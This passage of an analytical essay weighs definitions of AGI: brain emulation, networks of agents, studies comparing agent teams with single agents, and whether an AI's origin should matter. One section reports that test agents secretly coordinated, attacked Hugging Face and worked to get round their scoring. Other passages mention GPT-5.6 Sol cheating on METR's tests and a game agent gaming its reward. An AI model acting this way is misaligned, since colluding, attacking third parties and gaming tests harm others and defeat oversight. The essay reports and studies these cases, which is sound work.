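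Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that scanning dead tissue won't be enough, even with laboratory experiments on living cells to fill the gaps. Much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses, and he thinks only tiny probes in a living brain could measure it on a large scale, but nobody has built them. Zanichelli and colleagues propose instead to measure both structure and activity thoroughly in small animals, learn how structure predicts activity, and apply the result to larger brains. This would avoid recording every neuron in a person's head, but it depends on inferring activity from structure, which they call an unsolved problem. Eth's probes may prove unnecessary, but his doubt about dead tissue still stands.

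### What researchers have modelled

The table shows how far the work had got by September 2025, when Zanichelli and colleagues published their survey.

| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Wiring | What models reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from about ten individuals | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical, with 136 modelled neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Images of whole brains, with corrections under way | How strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, with about 3,000 modelled neurons |
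| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Neural responses and circuit functions involved in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | Activity of cortical circuits, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 16,000 identified cells | No individual's behaviour; test runs approached the brain's size with simplified neurons |

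The mouse sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and researchers have checked only a small fraction of its neurons. They are now working towards a sample of ten cubic millimetres. The human sample is less than a millionth of a human brain, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its neurons.

The worm model in the table, BAAIWorm, came out in 2024. It has detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and feedback from the body's senses affects the neurons' activity. Its developers checked the electrical behaviour of five neurons against measurements from real cells, and estimated the properties of the others from neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity matched recordings. The wiring came from real worms, but much of what determines the activity came from this fitting. The model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and produces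 only one kind of behaviour.

The fly models have a stronger claim to cover a whole brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues define as at least 90% of its neurons. Impressively, measured wiring and fairly simple model neurons are enough to predict which cells take part in feeding. But predicting how known circuits respond is much easier than reproducing everything a particular fly would do, including its learned behavior.

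Giving a brain model a body can make it behave like a real animal, but that behaviour is poor evidence that the model emulates the animal's brain. A model called simZFish uses sight to keep its place in flowing water, as a real zebrafish larva does, and a robot with the same controller can do so in a river. Yet each unit in its network represents a population of neurons, and its developers fitted the network to recordings of behaviour and brain activity, without a complete wiring diagram.

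Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten features and found that none did well on all of them. By their standard, and by Sandberg and Bostrom's, nobody had emulated an animal. A model that combines data from many worms is at best a simulation of the species, since it copies no particular worm. Even a perfect emulation of a fly would not be an AGI, because an emulation is only as general as the brain it copies.

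### Between designed and copied

Eth distinguishes three main routes to human-level AI by how much they take from the brain. In the first, programmers devise algorithms from the ground up. He includes extensions of today's machine learning in this route. The second is neuromorphic AGI, which borrows some key features of the brain's architecture, and the third is whole brain emulation. His main aim is to compare their safety (section 8).

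Neuromorphic AGI and emulation require different kinds of knowledge. An engineer who wants to borrow the brain's method of storing memories has to understand that method, but can ignore the exact position of each synapse and use an ordinary algorithm wherever the biology is unclear. Someone emulating a brain needs those synaptic details, and probably more computing power, but could succeed without knowing why the memory system works.

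There are many possibilities between neuromorphic AGI and emulation, and Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain among them. Such a brain might have typical human wiring and cell types, drawn from many people, without being a copy of any of them. It would have nobody's memories, so it might have to learn language and everything else as a child does.

Fitting a model to data further blurs the line between copying a brain and training a network. BAAIWorm's developers adjusted its synapses until its activity matched data, a process similar to training an ordinary neural network. If engineers measured the strength of every synapse in a woman's brain and used those values, they would be copying her. If they kept only her wiring and adjusted the strengths until the model talked like her, the result would be closer to the diary model, with an unusually complicated architecture. A real project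 would probably measure some values and fit the rest, and no particular proportion separates copying from training.

Engineers could also edit an emulation once it was running, perhaps by enlarging its memory or removing its need for sleep. It would still be recognisably a copy after a few changes, but after thousands, much of its ability might come from the engineers' changes. At the other end of the scale, artificial neural networks have borrowed from biology since their invention, though Eth doesn't count machine learning as neuromorphic.

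A definition of AGI that excludes brain emulations needs a criterion beyond whether a system resembles a brain. One possible criterion is whether the system's abilities come mainly from its developers' work or from one person's genes and upbringing. Mixed cases would still be hard to classify, but people would know what they disagreed about.

### Would an emulated adult qualify?

Suppose researchers make a perfect emulation of a 45-year-old bus driver who has never written code. Leaving aside its origin, the emulation would meet some of the capacity conditions from earlier sections and fail others.

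| What the system must do | Would she meet it at first? |
|---|---|
| Find procedures for unfamiliar problems | Yes, as well as the original driver |
| Write working programs | No |
| Achieve goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | She would get the driver's score, but the measure has no pass mark |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No |
| Reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks (Competent AGI) | Almost certainly not |
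| Score 100% on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | Very unlikely |
| Beat the median adult in all ten of DeepMind's faculties | Unlikely |

The emulated driver would fail many tests of human-level ability, even though her cognition would be human by construction, because most of these tests combine the strengths of many people. She would have to compete with accountants at accounting and with translators at translating, which no one person can do. Under definitions based on such tests, a system can have general intelligence in the everyday sense, as the driver does, and still fall short of AGI.

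Programming shows the difference most clearly. She could devise procedures, such as a route around a closed road or a way to calm an angry passenger, but she couldn't write them in a programming language. A definition that requires programming ability would exclude her on her first day and might admit her after a course. A definition based on what a system can learn, instead of what it can do now, would probably include her from the start.

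This assumes that the emulation can learn. If its synapses stayed fixed after the scan, it would remember the person's childhood but form no lasting new memories, much like the language models in section 4. Sandberg and Bostrom require the full human capacity to learn even for an emulation that is only typical of the species. An emulation without it might convince the person's friends in a short conversation but would be useless for a job that took weeks to master.

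Running on a computer might also give her advantages that the driver lacks. Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times as fast as people. At that speed, she could finish a three-year degree in a little over a day. But Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than people if computing power is the bottleneck.

A company could also copy her and train each copy for a different job. Together the copies might do most paid work, though each would still have only one profession. If OpenAI's definition lets many systems share the work (section 3), the group might meet it even if no single copy did. METR's standard of expert work would be easier to meet if the company emulated a variety of experts from the start. Neither approach would make any individual emulation more general than a person.

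### Is emulation the only way?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go to the opposite extreme from authors who exclude emulations. They think only an emulation could be an AGI, and that nobody can make one. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to make a software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system".
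2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
3. The human brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict the behaviour of such systems well enough.
4. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that statistical models can't capture what they call complex systems, because averaging such a system's behaviour over time and space loses essential information, and because what the system does next depends on more than the last step or two. They compare building an AGI to building a perpetual motion machine.

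Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that present methods can't model the brain. There is a proof that no general method can tell which programs will stop (section 2), but they give no comparable proof about brains. They often write of "existing" mathematics or of what "we" are unable to model, which leaves room for new methods. To rule those out, they cite physicists who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics would never come. Rapaport points out that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus.

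He also rejects the demand that a machine be perfect. People misunderstand puns, drive badly and respond wrongly in emergencies, and manage with a very incomplete picture of the world. A machine that made mistakes at a similar rate would be as intelligent as people are. Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of complex systems include steam engines, which engineers built without an exact mathematical model.

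Landgrebe and Smith might answer that small errors grow, since they expect any approximate model to deviate exponentially from the real system. Rapaport interprets this as a claim about how much computation a complete model would take, which seems to miss their point. Sandberg and Bostrom's treatment of chaos is a better reply. A weather model can produce a year of realistic Paris weather even though it can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next year. Likewise, an emulated driver would only have to say the kind of thing the original might have said, not exactly what the original would have said next Tuesday.

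A person's behaviour today depends on things that happened decades ago, but presumably only because those events left traces in the brain. If the model's state x(t) includes those traces, the next step can depend on the present state alone, so dependence on the distant past is not a fatal problem either. Measuring all the traces may be impossible in practice, but that would be a failure of scanning and is not mathematically inevitable.

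The most serious version of their objection concerns scale separation. If tiny molecular events constantly changed what a person thought, beyond the effects of ordinary noise, a model that left them out would make errors that the original brain would not. Only experiments can show whether brains work like this. The fly models suggest that some circuits can tolerate a lot of simplification, but a fly's feeding circuit is far simpler than a human mind.

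Rapaport denies that AGI would be impossible even if emulation were. He takes AI to be the study of how much cognition a computer can carry out, by whatever means. Most researchers would be satisfied with a simulation that had the right abilities, without copying how the brain produces them. Landgrebe and Smith thus need separate evidence for their first premise, and recent systems make it harder to defend. They argued that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network whose replies would suit a whole conversation. Rapaport notes that ChatGPT arguably gives such replies, although he doubts that it understands them. GPT-6 Astra also did better on unfamiliar games (section 3) than one would expect if broad learning required a copy of a brain.

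These systems don't prove that designed software can meet every standard for AGI. But if such software eventually did all the work that people do, the first premise would be false as a claim about engineering. Landgrebe and Smith could keep that premise only by including emulation in the definition of AGI, and then "AGI is impossible" would no longer imply anything about what machines can do.

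## General intelligence that emerges from networks

A brain emulation would get its general intelligence from one person, whereas in network emergence (section 1) no single member of the network would have general intelligence. Some writers expect the internet to become intelligent without anyone planning it. Others think that people and machines organised together already form a superhuman intelligence. The most important claim for defining AGI is that many AI systems, each too limited to count as AGI, could together have general intelligence.

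### The global brain

The idea that the internet could become a thinking system is called the "global brain". Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, has developed it since the 1990s. He compares the web to a brain in which links between pages act as synapses. Brains learn partly by strengthening the connections they use, and Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen proposed that the web could do the same. Software would strengthen a link whenever someone followed it. If many people went from page A to page B and then to page C, the software would add a direct link from A to C. The web would gradually learn which ideas belong together, though no user meant to teach it. Goertzel, in his 2002 book *Creating Internet Intelligence*, gave AI programs running on the network a larger role in its thinking.

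Search engines and recommendation systems now learn from people's clicks in a similar way. But engineers designed them to rank pages and videos, and what they learn has little other use. The web has contributed much more to general AI by supplying text to train language models, which are designed software.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers the objection that it would be incredible for machine intelligence to appear by accident when engineers find it hard to produce on purpose. He thinks gradual emergence is more plausible, in which many people improve search, data formats, software agents and the rules by which programs communicate, each for their own reasons, until the parts they designed add up to something more unified that nobody planned.

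### Organisations as superhuman intelligences

A research institute can solve a problem that no member of its staff fully understands. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann apply this idea to civilisation as a whole. They consider it "already a superintelligence", made up of human and machine intelligences and vastly more intelligent than any individual. They think it tends to grow in certain directions but doesn't want anything. They also call corporations and nation states existing superintelligences.

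Bostrom describes better networks and organisations as a possible path to superintelligence, but he sets a higher standard. His "collective superintelligence" has to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Those systems include today's organisations, so an organisation doesn't qualify just by surpassing a single person. He and Peterson's group could agree on what a large company can do and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence, because they compare it with different things.

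### Specialised systems that are general together

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions the assumption that advanced AI must resemble a mind pursuing its own goals. Developers build AI to provide services, such as translation, and Drexler expects them to automate more and more tasks until the services cover nearly every task. He calls the result "comprehensive AI services", which would include the service of developing new services. Drexler equates general intelligence with this general ability to develop capabilities, and no single agent has to have it. The Kludge AI from section 1 would be stuck on a problem that none of its parts could solve, but Drexler's services could build a new part.

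In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a less orderly version, which they call patchwork AGI. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people can routinely do, and suggest that a network of agents might reach this level before any single agent does. The agents would pass each task to whichever had the best skills or tools for it, and split up tasks that none could do alone.

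Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks mainly because of cost. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often use a cheaper one that is good enough, which creates a market for specialists. AI agents can also exchange messages faster than people can, and one coordinator can deal with every member directly, without layers of managers. The researchers consider it essential to have standard communication protocols, which let agents find and use each other's skills.

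Suppose a museum has the handwritten account books of a Portuguese cork merchant and wants a report in English on how his profits changed. It has three specialised AI systems. One transcribes old handwriting, another translates Portuguese into English, and a third analyses figures. None of them can produce the report. A router, which is a program that takes requests and assigns work, could organise them as follows:

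1. It divides the request into transcription, translation and analysis, and works out that they have to happen in that order.
2. It sends the scanned pages to the transcriber, the typed text to the translator, and the translated accounts to the analyst.
3. It checks the results as they come back. For example, it compares the yearly totals with the merchant's own and returns any pages that don't match.
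4. It combines the analyst's figures with the translated notes that explain them, and sends the museum one report.

The same specialists could translate a handwritten letter or find the average price in a typed English invoice. Three specialists can form 15 different chains if none appears twice in a chain, and ten can form almost ten million. Most of these chains would be useless, but the useful ones can still far outnumber the specialists. However, no chain can supply a skill that all its members lack, so the museum would need a new specialist if the merchant kept his accounts in a private code.

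### How errors multiply

Suppose each specialist does its step correctly 90% of the time, errors are independent, and any error makes the report wrong. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.9³, or about 73%. If the router chooses the right plan 95% of the time, the chance of a correct report falls to about 69%.

Checking can help a lot. Suppose the router catches 80% of the specialists' errors, never rejects correct work, and lets the specialist try once more. Each step then succeeds with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 97.2%, and the chance of a correct report rises to 87%. The benefit is greater in longer chains:

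| Steps by specialists | All correct, no checks | All correct, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 92% |
| 10 | 35% | 75% |
| 30 | 4% | 43% |

These figures leave out the router's choice of plan and assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the transcriber always mistakes the merchant's sevens for ones, trying again won't help. Single agents also make mistakes in long tasks, so a team should be compared with one agent doing the same work.

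The example also shows a difficulty with the claim that such a network would be general even though no member was. The router has to interpret the museum's request, account for what each specialist can do, and detect results that look wrong. If it can do this for any request, it may already be close to AGI, and the specialists would be its tools. If it can only follow plans that someone wrote in advance, the network is another Kludge AI. The patchwork claim needs a router between these two cases, such as one that can manage work well but can't do the work itself.

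A better router could make the same specialists much more capable. This is one reason Tomašev and colleagues think patchwork AGI could arrive suddenly. They also think it might not need a central router, because agents could find each other and buy the skills they lack.

### Do teams of agents outperform single agents?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the members worked alone and a program joined their outputs. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that assigned and checked work, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct discussion between members. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and a similar limit on total steps.

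The table gives average success rates. The figures marked "about" come from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | About 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | About 21% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | About 56% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
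| Working at a command line | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Working in a team changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all the tasks and kinds of team. The effect depended on whether the work could be divided. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed a firm's operations. A single agent can make a wall in Minecraft in three steps: look up the recipe, arrange the blocks and craft the wall. A team split this job unnecessarily, giving one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, and used much of its budget on messages.

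Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, although the best office teams improved on a success rate of 63%. The statistical model behind this finding explained only about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, but it identified the best arrangement in 87% of such cases. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so small differences in their results mean little.

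Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Error amplification had no statistically significant effect on performance once the analysis controlled for other features of the teams.

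Many other studies compare a team with a single answer from one agent, although the team uses far more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the difference. If K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest answers, the debate costs as much as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

separate attempts by one agent, where r is the share of an attempt's text that is the answer and not the prompt. With five agents, two rounds and r equal to one half, this comes to 20 attempts.

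A fairer baseline lets one agent try several times and takes the most common answer. In experiments by Choi and colleagues that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, single answers were right 67.0% of the time on average. Debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%, but a simple vote on five answers, with no discussion, raised it to 74.7%. Across nine studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they lost their advantage when compared with repeated attempts.

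Debate between agents can reduce accuracy, because they sometimes persuade each other to abandon correct answers. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents with wrong answers switch to the right one and 10% of those with right answers switch to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, so a team that starts at 60% improves but one that starts at 80% gets worse.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same reasoning budget to answer questions that required linking several facts. With a budget of 500 tokens (word fragments), single agents averaged 39% and the best kind of team 38%. Teams did better than single agents with only 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela also argue from information theory that a summary can't contain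 more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that reads everything and uses it perfectly will therefore do at least as well as one that receives only the summary. Real models use long or cluttered material imperfectly, so teams can still have an advantage.

Other work from 2026 finds similar limits:

- *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that dividing roles added 1.5 percentage points at equal cost, well within chance. A team with two to three times the computation only tied with the single agent.
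- In software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the number of tokens used per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination made each agent more expensive.
- *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) weighs the cost of passing work between agents against a single agent's growing difficulty with long tasks. It uses measurements of both to predict how long a task must be before dividing it pays off.

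These results are evidence against the idea that adding agents reliably produces more intelligence. They are weaker evidence against patchwork AGI, which depends on agents having different skills, tools or information. In the main comparisons by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela, all the agents in a team ran on the same model, so their skills did not differ.

Variety matters because messages between agents can add information only when the agents know different things. In one simple puzzle, three agents each see a different coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. Any one or two of them can do no better than guess, but all three together can always answer correctly. Even when agents know different things, they have to share what they know and use it properly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by giving agents different clues to a multiple-choice question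 with four options. After debating, they did worse than random guessing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. Some had impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they learned from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

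The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent became a leading coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed parts of their work to each other, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with the coordinator. The group developed signals for claiming a job, pausing it or objecting to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a lot of time. But the agents also duplicated work and had conflicts.

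In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), a METR researcher who had no part in the investigation called the group a "complex mini-society of AIs". That reasonably describes its organisation, but it doesn't show that the group was a new general intelligence. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so they had little of the variety that a patchwork needs. Their shared projects served one narrow aim, to get passing scores on their tests, and nobody tested whether the group could do a wider range of tasks than its members.

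The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scoring would check how they had reached their answers, and they put a great deal of work into getting round this check. Adding more copies of the same model did not correct the error.

The evidence for coordination has limits too. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. One researcher also told them that the agents' training had in some cases included working with other agents, so the cooperation may not have been entirely spontaneous. The incident is good evidence that current agents can organise a large project without a human manager, but much weaker evidence about how general such a group can be.

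### What makes a network one system?

If a network can be an AGI, there has to be a way to tell a single system from many connected systems. A useful first test is whether someone can give the whole network a task and get back a finished result. The museum's router and specialists pass this test. A stock market fails because nobody can give it a task such as writing a report, even though it combines information from millions of traders.

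It also matters whether the connections between members contribute anything. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range to count as general. The experiments on teams show that "alone" needs a careful definition. A member working alone should get the same total time, tools and number of attempts as the network. Otherwise, five independent attempts could pass for collective intelligence. Members' memory also matters, since changing only the harness greatly changed GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score (section 3).

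Tomašev and colleagues also propose watching for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information. A group that breaks up after one project is harder to treat as a single system. Much of the activity against Hugging Face stopped within days, when many agents' runs ended, including those of the central coordinators. By then, the attack had produced little that helped with the tests.

As individual agents improve, one of them can also become able to do what previously took a patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the patchwork idea with a financial report that needs one agent to search for news, another to read company filings, a third to run code and an orchestrator to combine the results. A single agent with all these tools could do the whole job, so the ability would no longer belong only to the group. Tomašev and colleagues based their case for networks partly on the fact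 that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks, but METR's estimates for newer models are much longer (section 2). The more a single agent can do, the less likely it is that a network will reach AGI first, though cheap specialist agents may still make networks worth building.

None of these tests settles who is responsible when a network causes harm (section 8).

### Firms and states

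A large firm passes most of these tests. It accepts tasks, coordinates its staff, lasts for decades and does things that no employee could do alone. The simplest reason not to call a traditional firm an AGI is that human minds do its thinking, so it isn't artificial in the relevant sense, even though people designed its rules. Counting such firms would also mean that AGI has existed for centuries, which would make the term useless for discussing what AI might change.

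Modern firms are harder to classify because software does some of their cognitive work. One test is to consider what a firm could still do without either its people or its AI systems. A law firm would work more slowly without its AI systems, but those systems could not run the practice without the lawyers, though they might produce documents. The firm's generality therefore still comes mainly from people. That conclusion would change if the AI systems could continue to take on new kinds of case without them.

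Tomašev and colleagues admit that human participation arguably makes patchwork AGI trivial. They would still count a network as AGI in a weaker sense if people did only narrow or physical tasks while AI agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. This condition fits poorly with the paper's description elsewhere of AGI as a mature economy of agents in which people mainly orchestrate and verify. If people orchestrate the agents, they may be supplying the ability that makes the network general.

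Requiring the agents to set their own objectives also seems too strict, since a single system could count as AGI even if a customer tells it what to do. A more consistent definition would let people choose the goal but require the AI systems to work out how to achieve it, assign the work and judge the results.

A definition of AGI that admits networks should also limit the credit they get for hired help by counting only the cognitive work that their artificial members do. Otherwise, a fairly simple purchasing program with a bank account could qualify by paying translators, accountants and plumbers to do almost any job, without being able to do any of the work itself. A network that hired a plumber to fix a pipe could still meet a definition limited to mental work, but if it paid an engineer to find out why the pipe kept bursting, it would not get credit for the diagnosis.

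## Why some authors limit AGI to programmed systems

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has co-written papers that differ on whether a brain emulation is an AGI. In 2017, he and Anthony Barrett put emulations in a separate category from AGI. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, acknowledged that authors sometimes make this distinction, and cited the 2017 paper as their example. But they counted emulations as AGI because these are "computational entities with general intelligence".

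The two papers defined AGI differently because they had different purposes. The earlier one traced how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and the later one tried to list every active AGI project. Fitzgerald and colleagues didn't cite any discovery about brains as a reason for the change.

### How Barrett and Baum classified AI

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, start from a "seed AI", an AI that can create better AIs, which then create even better ones. They use a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers draw for systems such as nuclear power plants. The disaster is at the top, and each layer below shows events that could cause those in the layer above.

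A seed AI can come from either of two main branches, or from a third for anything that fits neither. One main branch is whole brain emulation. The other is "AI of novel design", whose design is at least partly not based on the human brain. It has four branches of its own:

- AGI, with about human-level or greater intelligence in all respects
- a specialist in self-improvement, which is worse than people at most things but has a talent for coding and AI research
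- neuromorphic AI
- any other new design

An emulation of a very capable person might come close to this description of AGI, and it falls outside the category only because Barrett and Baum place it elsewhere in the tree. They don't argue for this arrangement, though they say this part of the model draws heavily on a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They define AGI only "in this context", so they probably weren't recommending the definition for general use. They give almost the same reason for expecting emulations to start improving themselves as they do for AGIs, which is that people can design AI, so a machine with human abilities could too (Good's argument in section 2).

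Their branch for AGI includes networks or organisations of AIs, such as the internet "waking up", although nobody would have designed the result. Their category is therefore not limited to programmed systems in the sense of section 1.

Outright exclusions of emulations seem to be rare, and Fitzgerald and colleagues cite no other. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) contains a sentence that could be read as one, but it is too casual to count as an origin condition. Everitt and colleagues summarise the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that life has three stages, and say that in the third both software and hardware are "designed, as in an AGI". An emulation might not qualify, because evolution produced much of the brain's organisation. However, Tegmark's idea of design is broad enough to include a child's schooling, and Everitt and colleagues discuss emulation elsewhere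 in the review as a possible path to safe AGI.

Heylighen separates networks from the kind of AGI that people usually worry about. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reports that he thinks a stand-alone computer is exceedingly unlikely to become superintelligent, and that he expects superintelligence to come from the global brain instead. This prediction about which systems will become superintelligent doesn't limit what "AGI" can mean.

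Few authors explicitly defend an origin condition, so the case for one has to come largely from arguments made for other purposes.

### Can people improve the method?

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) considers whether human-level AI would soon lead to something more intelligent. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. The step from AI to AI+ is easiest if people created the AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.

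Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. As Chalmers points out, getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children geniuses. Emulation has a similar limit. Once an emulation of the bus driver in section 5 is good enough, making it more accurate only makes it more like the original driver. Programmers, however, can improve almost any program. If developers reached human level by machine learning, they could probably improve the learning algorithm or continue the training.

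Chalmers does not limit "AGI" to systems that people can extend in this way. He counts emulations as AI, and his first argument that AI is possible is that people will eventually be able to emulate a brain. He also suggests that emulations could help produce AI+. Engineers might modify them or study them to learn how thinking works, and emulated researchers might find an extendible method sooner than people would if they ran on fast hardware or in large groups.

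If a company ran 1,000 copies of an emulated AI researcher at ten times human speed, the copies would do 10,000 years' worth of research in a year. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, so none of the copies would be AI+, but together they might design an AI+ system.

A system can also be extendible without being general. Barrett and Baum's self-improvement specialist is an example, and Chalmers allows that the path to superintelligence could in principle start well below human level. Conversely, a program might reach human level and then every attempt to improve it might fail. It could still do everything a person can do, so it would be odd to stop calling it AGI because those attempts failed.

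If the question is which routes could lead quickly to superintelligence, extendibility is therefore a good reason to study some of them first, but it doesn't justify denying that the others produce AGI.

### Who chooses the goals?

Another argument for an origin condition is that designers can choose a program's goals, whereas an emulation inherits a person's. Chalmers makes a similar distinction between "human-based" AI, which covers emulated and enhanced people, and all other AI. He expects human-based systems to share the basic values of the people they came from. Those values are imperfect, but people are familiar with the imperfections.

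For other systems, Chalmers says, the answer depends on how people make them. If programmers write an AI that follows decision theory, they have to give it a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. They can control what the AI values by choosing this function. With learning or artificial evolution, they can influence the final system only indirectly, through its starting state, the algorithm and the training. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would be the approach that succeeded, and today's leading models are trained instead.

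Nobody programs such a model line by line. Its behaviour depends mostly on numbers that training has adjusted (section 1), and it may have no line of code that states its goal. If the model pursues the wrong thing, developers can't simply correct a mistaken instruction. They have to change the training or restrict what the model can do, then test whether the change worked.

Everitt and colleagues describe an AI agent that OpenAI researchers trained to play a boat-racing game. The researchers chose a slightly wrong formula for rewarding the agent, and it learned to go round in circles and crash into obstacles instead of winning the race. They had not chosen that behaviour. A more recent example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on METR's tests (section 2), presumably without any developer asking it to.

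Developers can also have an AI learn the reward. In one method, a person watches pairs of short clips of the AI's behaviour and says which is better, and a second model learns to predict the person's choices. Developers then don't have to write a formula, but the second model may also not have learned what they intended. The person's choices may also be a poor guide to situations that don't resemble any of the clips.

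Designed systems can even take their goals from a particular human. Everitt and colleagues describe a program that learned acrobatic helicopter flight by watching a pilot and working out what the pilot was trying to achieve. It eventually flew better than the pilot. They also discuss a proposal to give a system some human values without copying anyone's brain. The system would start with values that all mammals share because of common brain circuits, then use machine learning to infer the details from human behaviour.

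An emulation's owner doesn't have to accept all of its inherited goals, either. Chalmers mentions that designers might adjust an emulation's values after setting it up, and that its new circumstances could change some of them. For instance, a normal desire for self-preservation might lead emulations to value emulations more highly than everyone else does.

The source of a system's goals matters a great deal for safety research, but the division between programmed systems and emulations doesn't capture the important differences. Developers have to study a trained model to find out its goals, as they would with an emulation, whereas a programmer who writes a utility function can read it. If the argument about goals justified restricting AGI by origin, it would exclude most current AI along with emulations.

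### Does a risk model need a single pathway?

Barrett and Baum's fault tree suggests a more practical argument. Each route to advanced AI has its own causes, so an analyst might want "AGI" to refer to only one route.

Emulation fails if any of its main steps (section 5) fails, so a ban on brain scanning would be enough to prevent it. The ban would not affect software developers, because they don't need a brain scanner. Barrett and Baum therefore give a review board, which would assess the safety of research projects, a different influence on each route.

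Keeping the routes separate also prevents double counting. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of someone building a seed AI from designed software and a 10% chance of someone building one by emulation, and that the two are independent. The chance of at least one is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37%. An analyst who counted emulation both under AGI and as a separate route, and treated the two entries as independent, would get about 43%.

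But the result is 37% whether emulation appears under AGI or beside it, as long as it appears once. Barrett and Baum already give networks their own place under AGI, where a review board's influence on them can differ from its influence on other AGI projects. They could have done the same with emulations.

Barrett and Baum's model gives them a reason to use separate names, although they don't mention it. They list "mind uploading", which means transferring a person's mind to a computer, among the ways to enhance people so that they can keep up with AI. Emulation is thus both a possible cause of the catastrophe and a possible defence against it, and using the same word for both might confuse readers. But separate names might hide the fact that the same emulation could play either role, and Barrett and Baum warn that enhanced people might create unsafe superintelligence.

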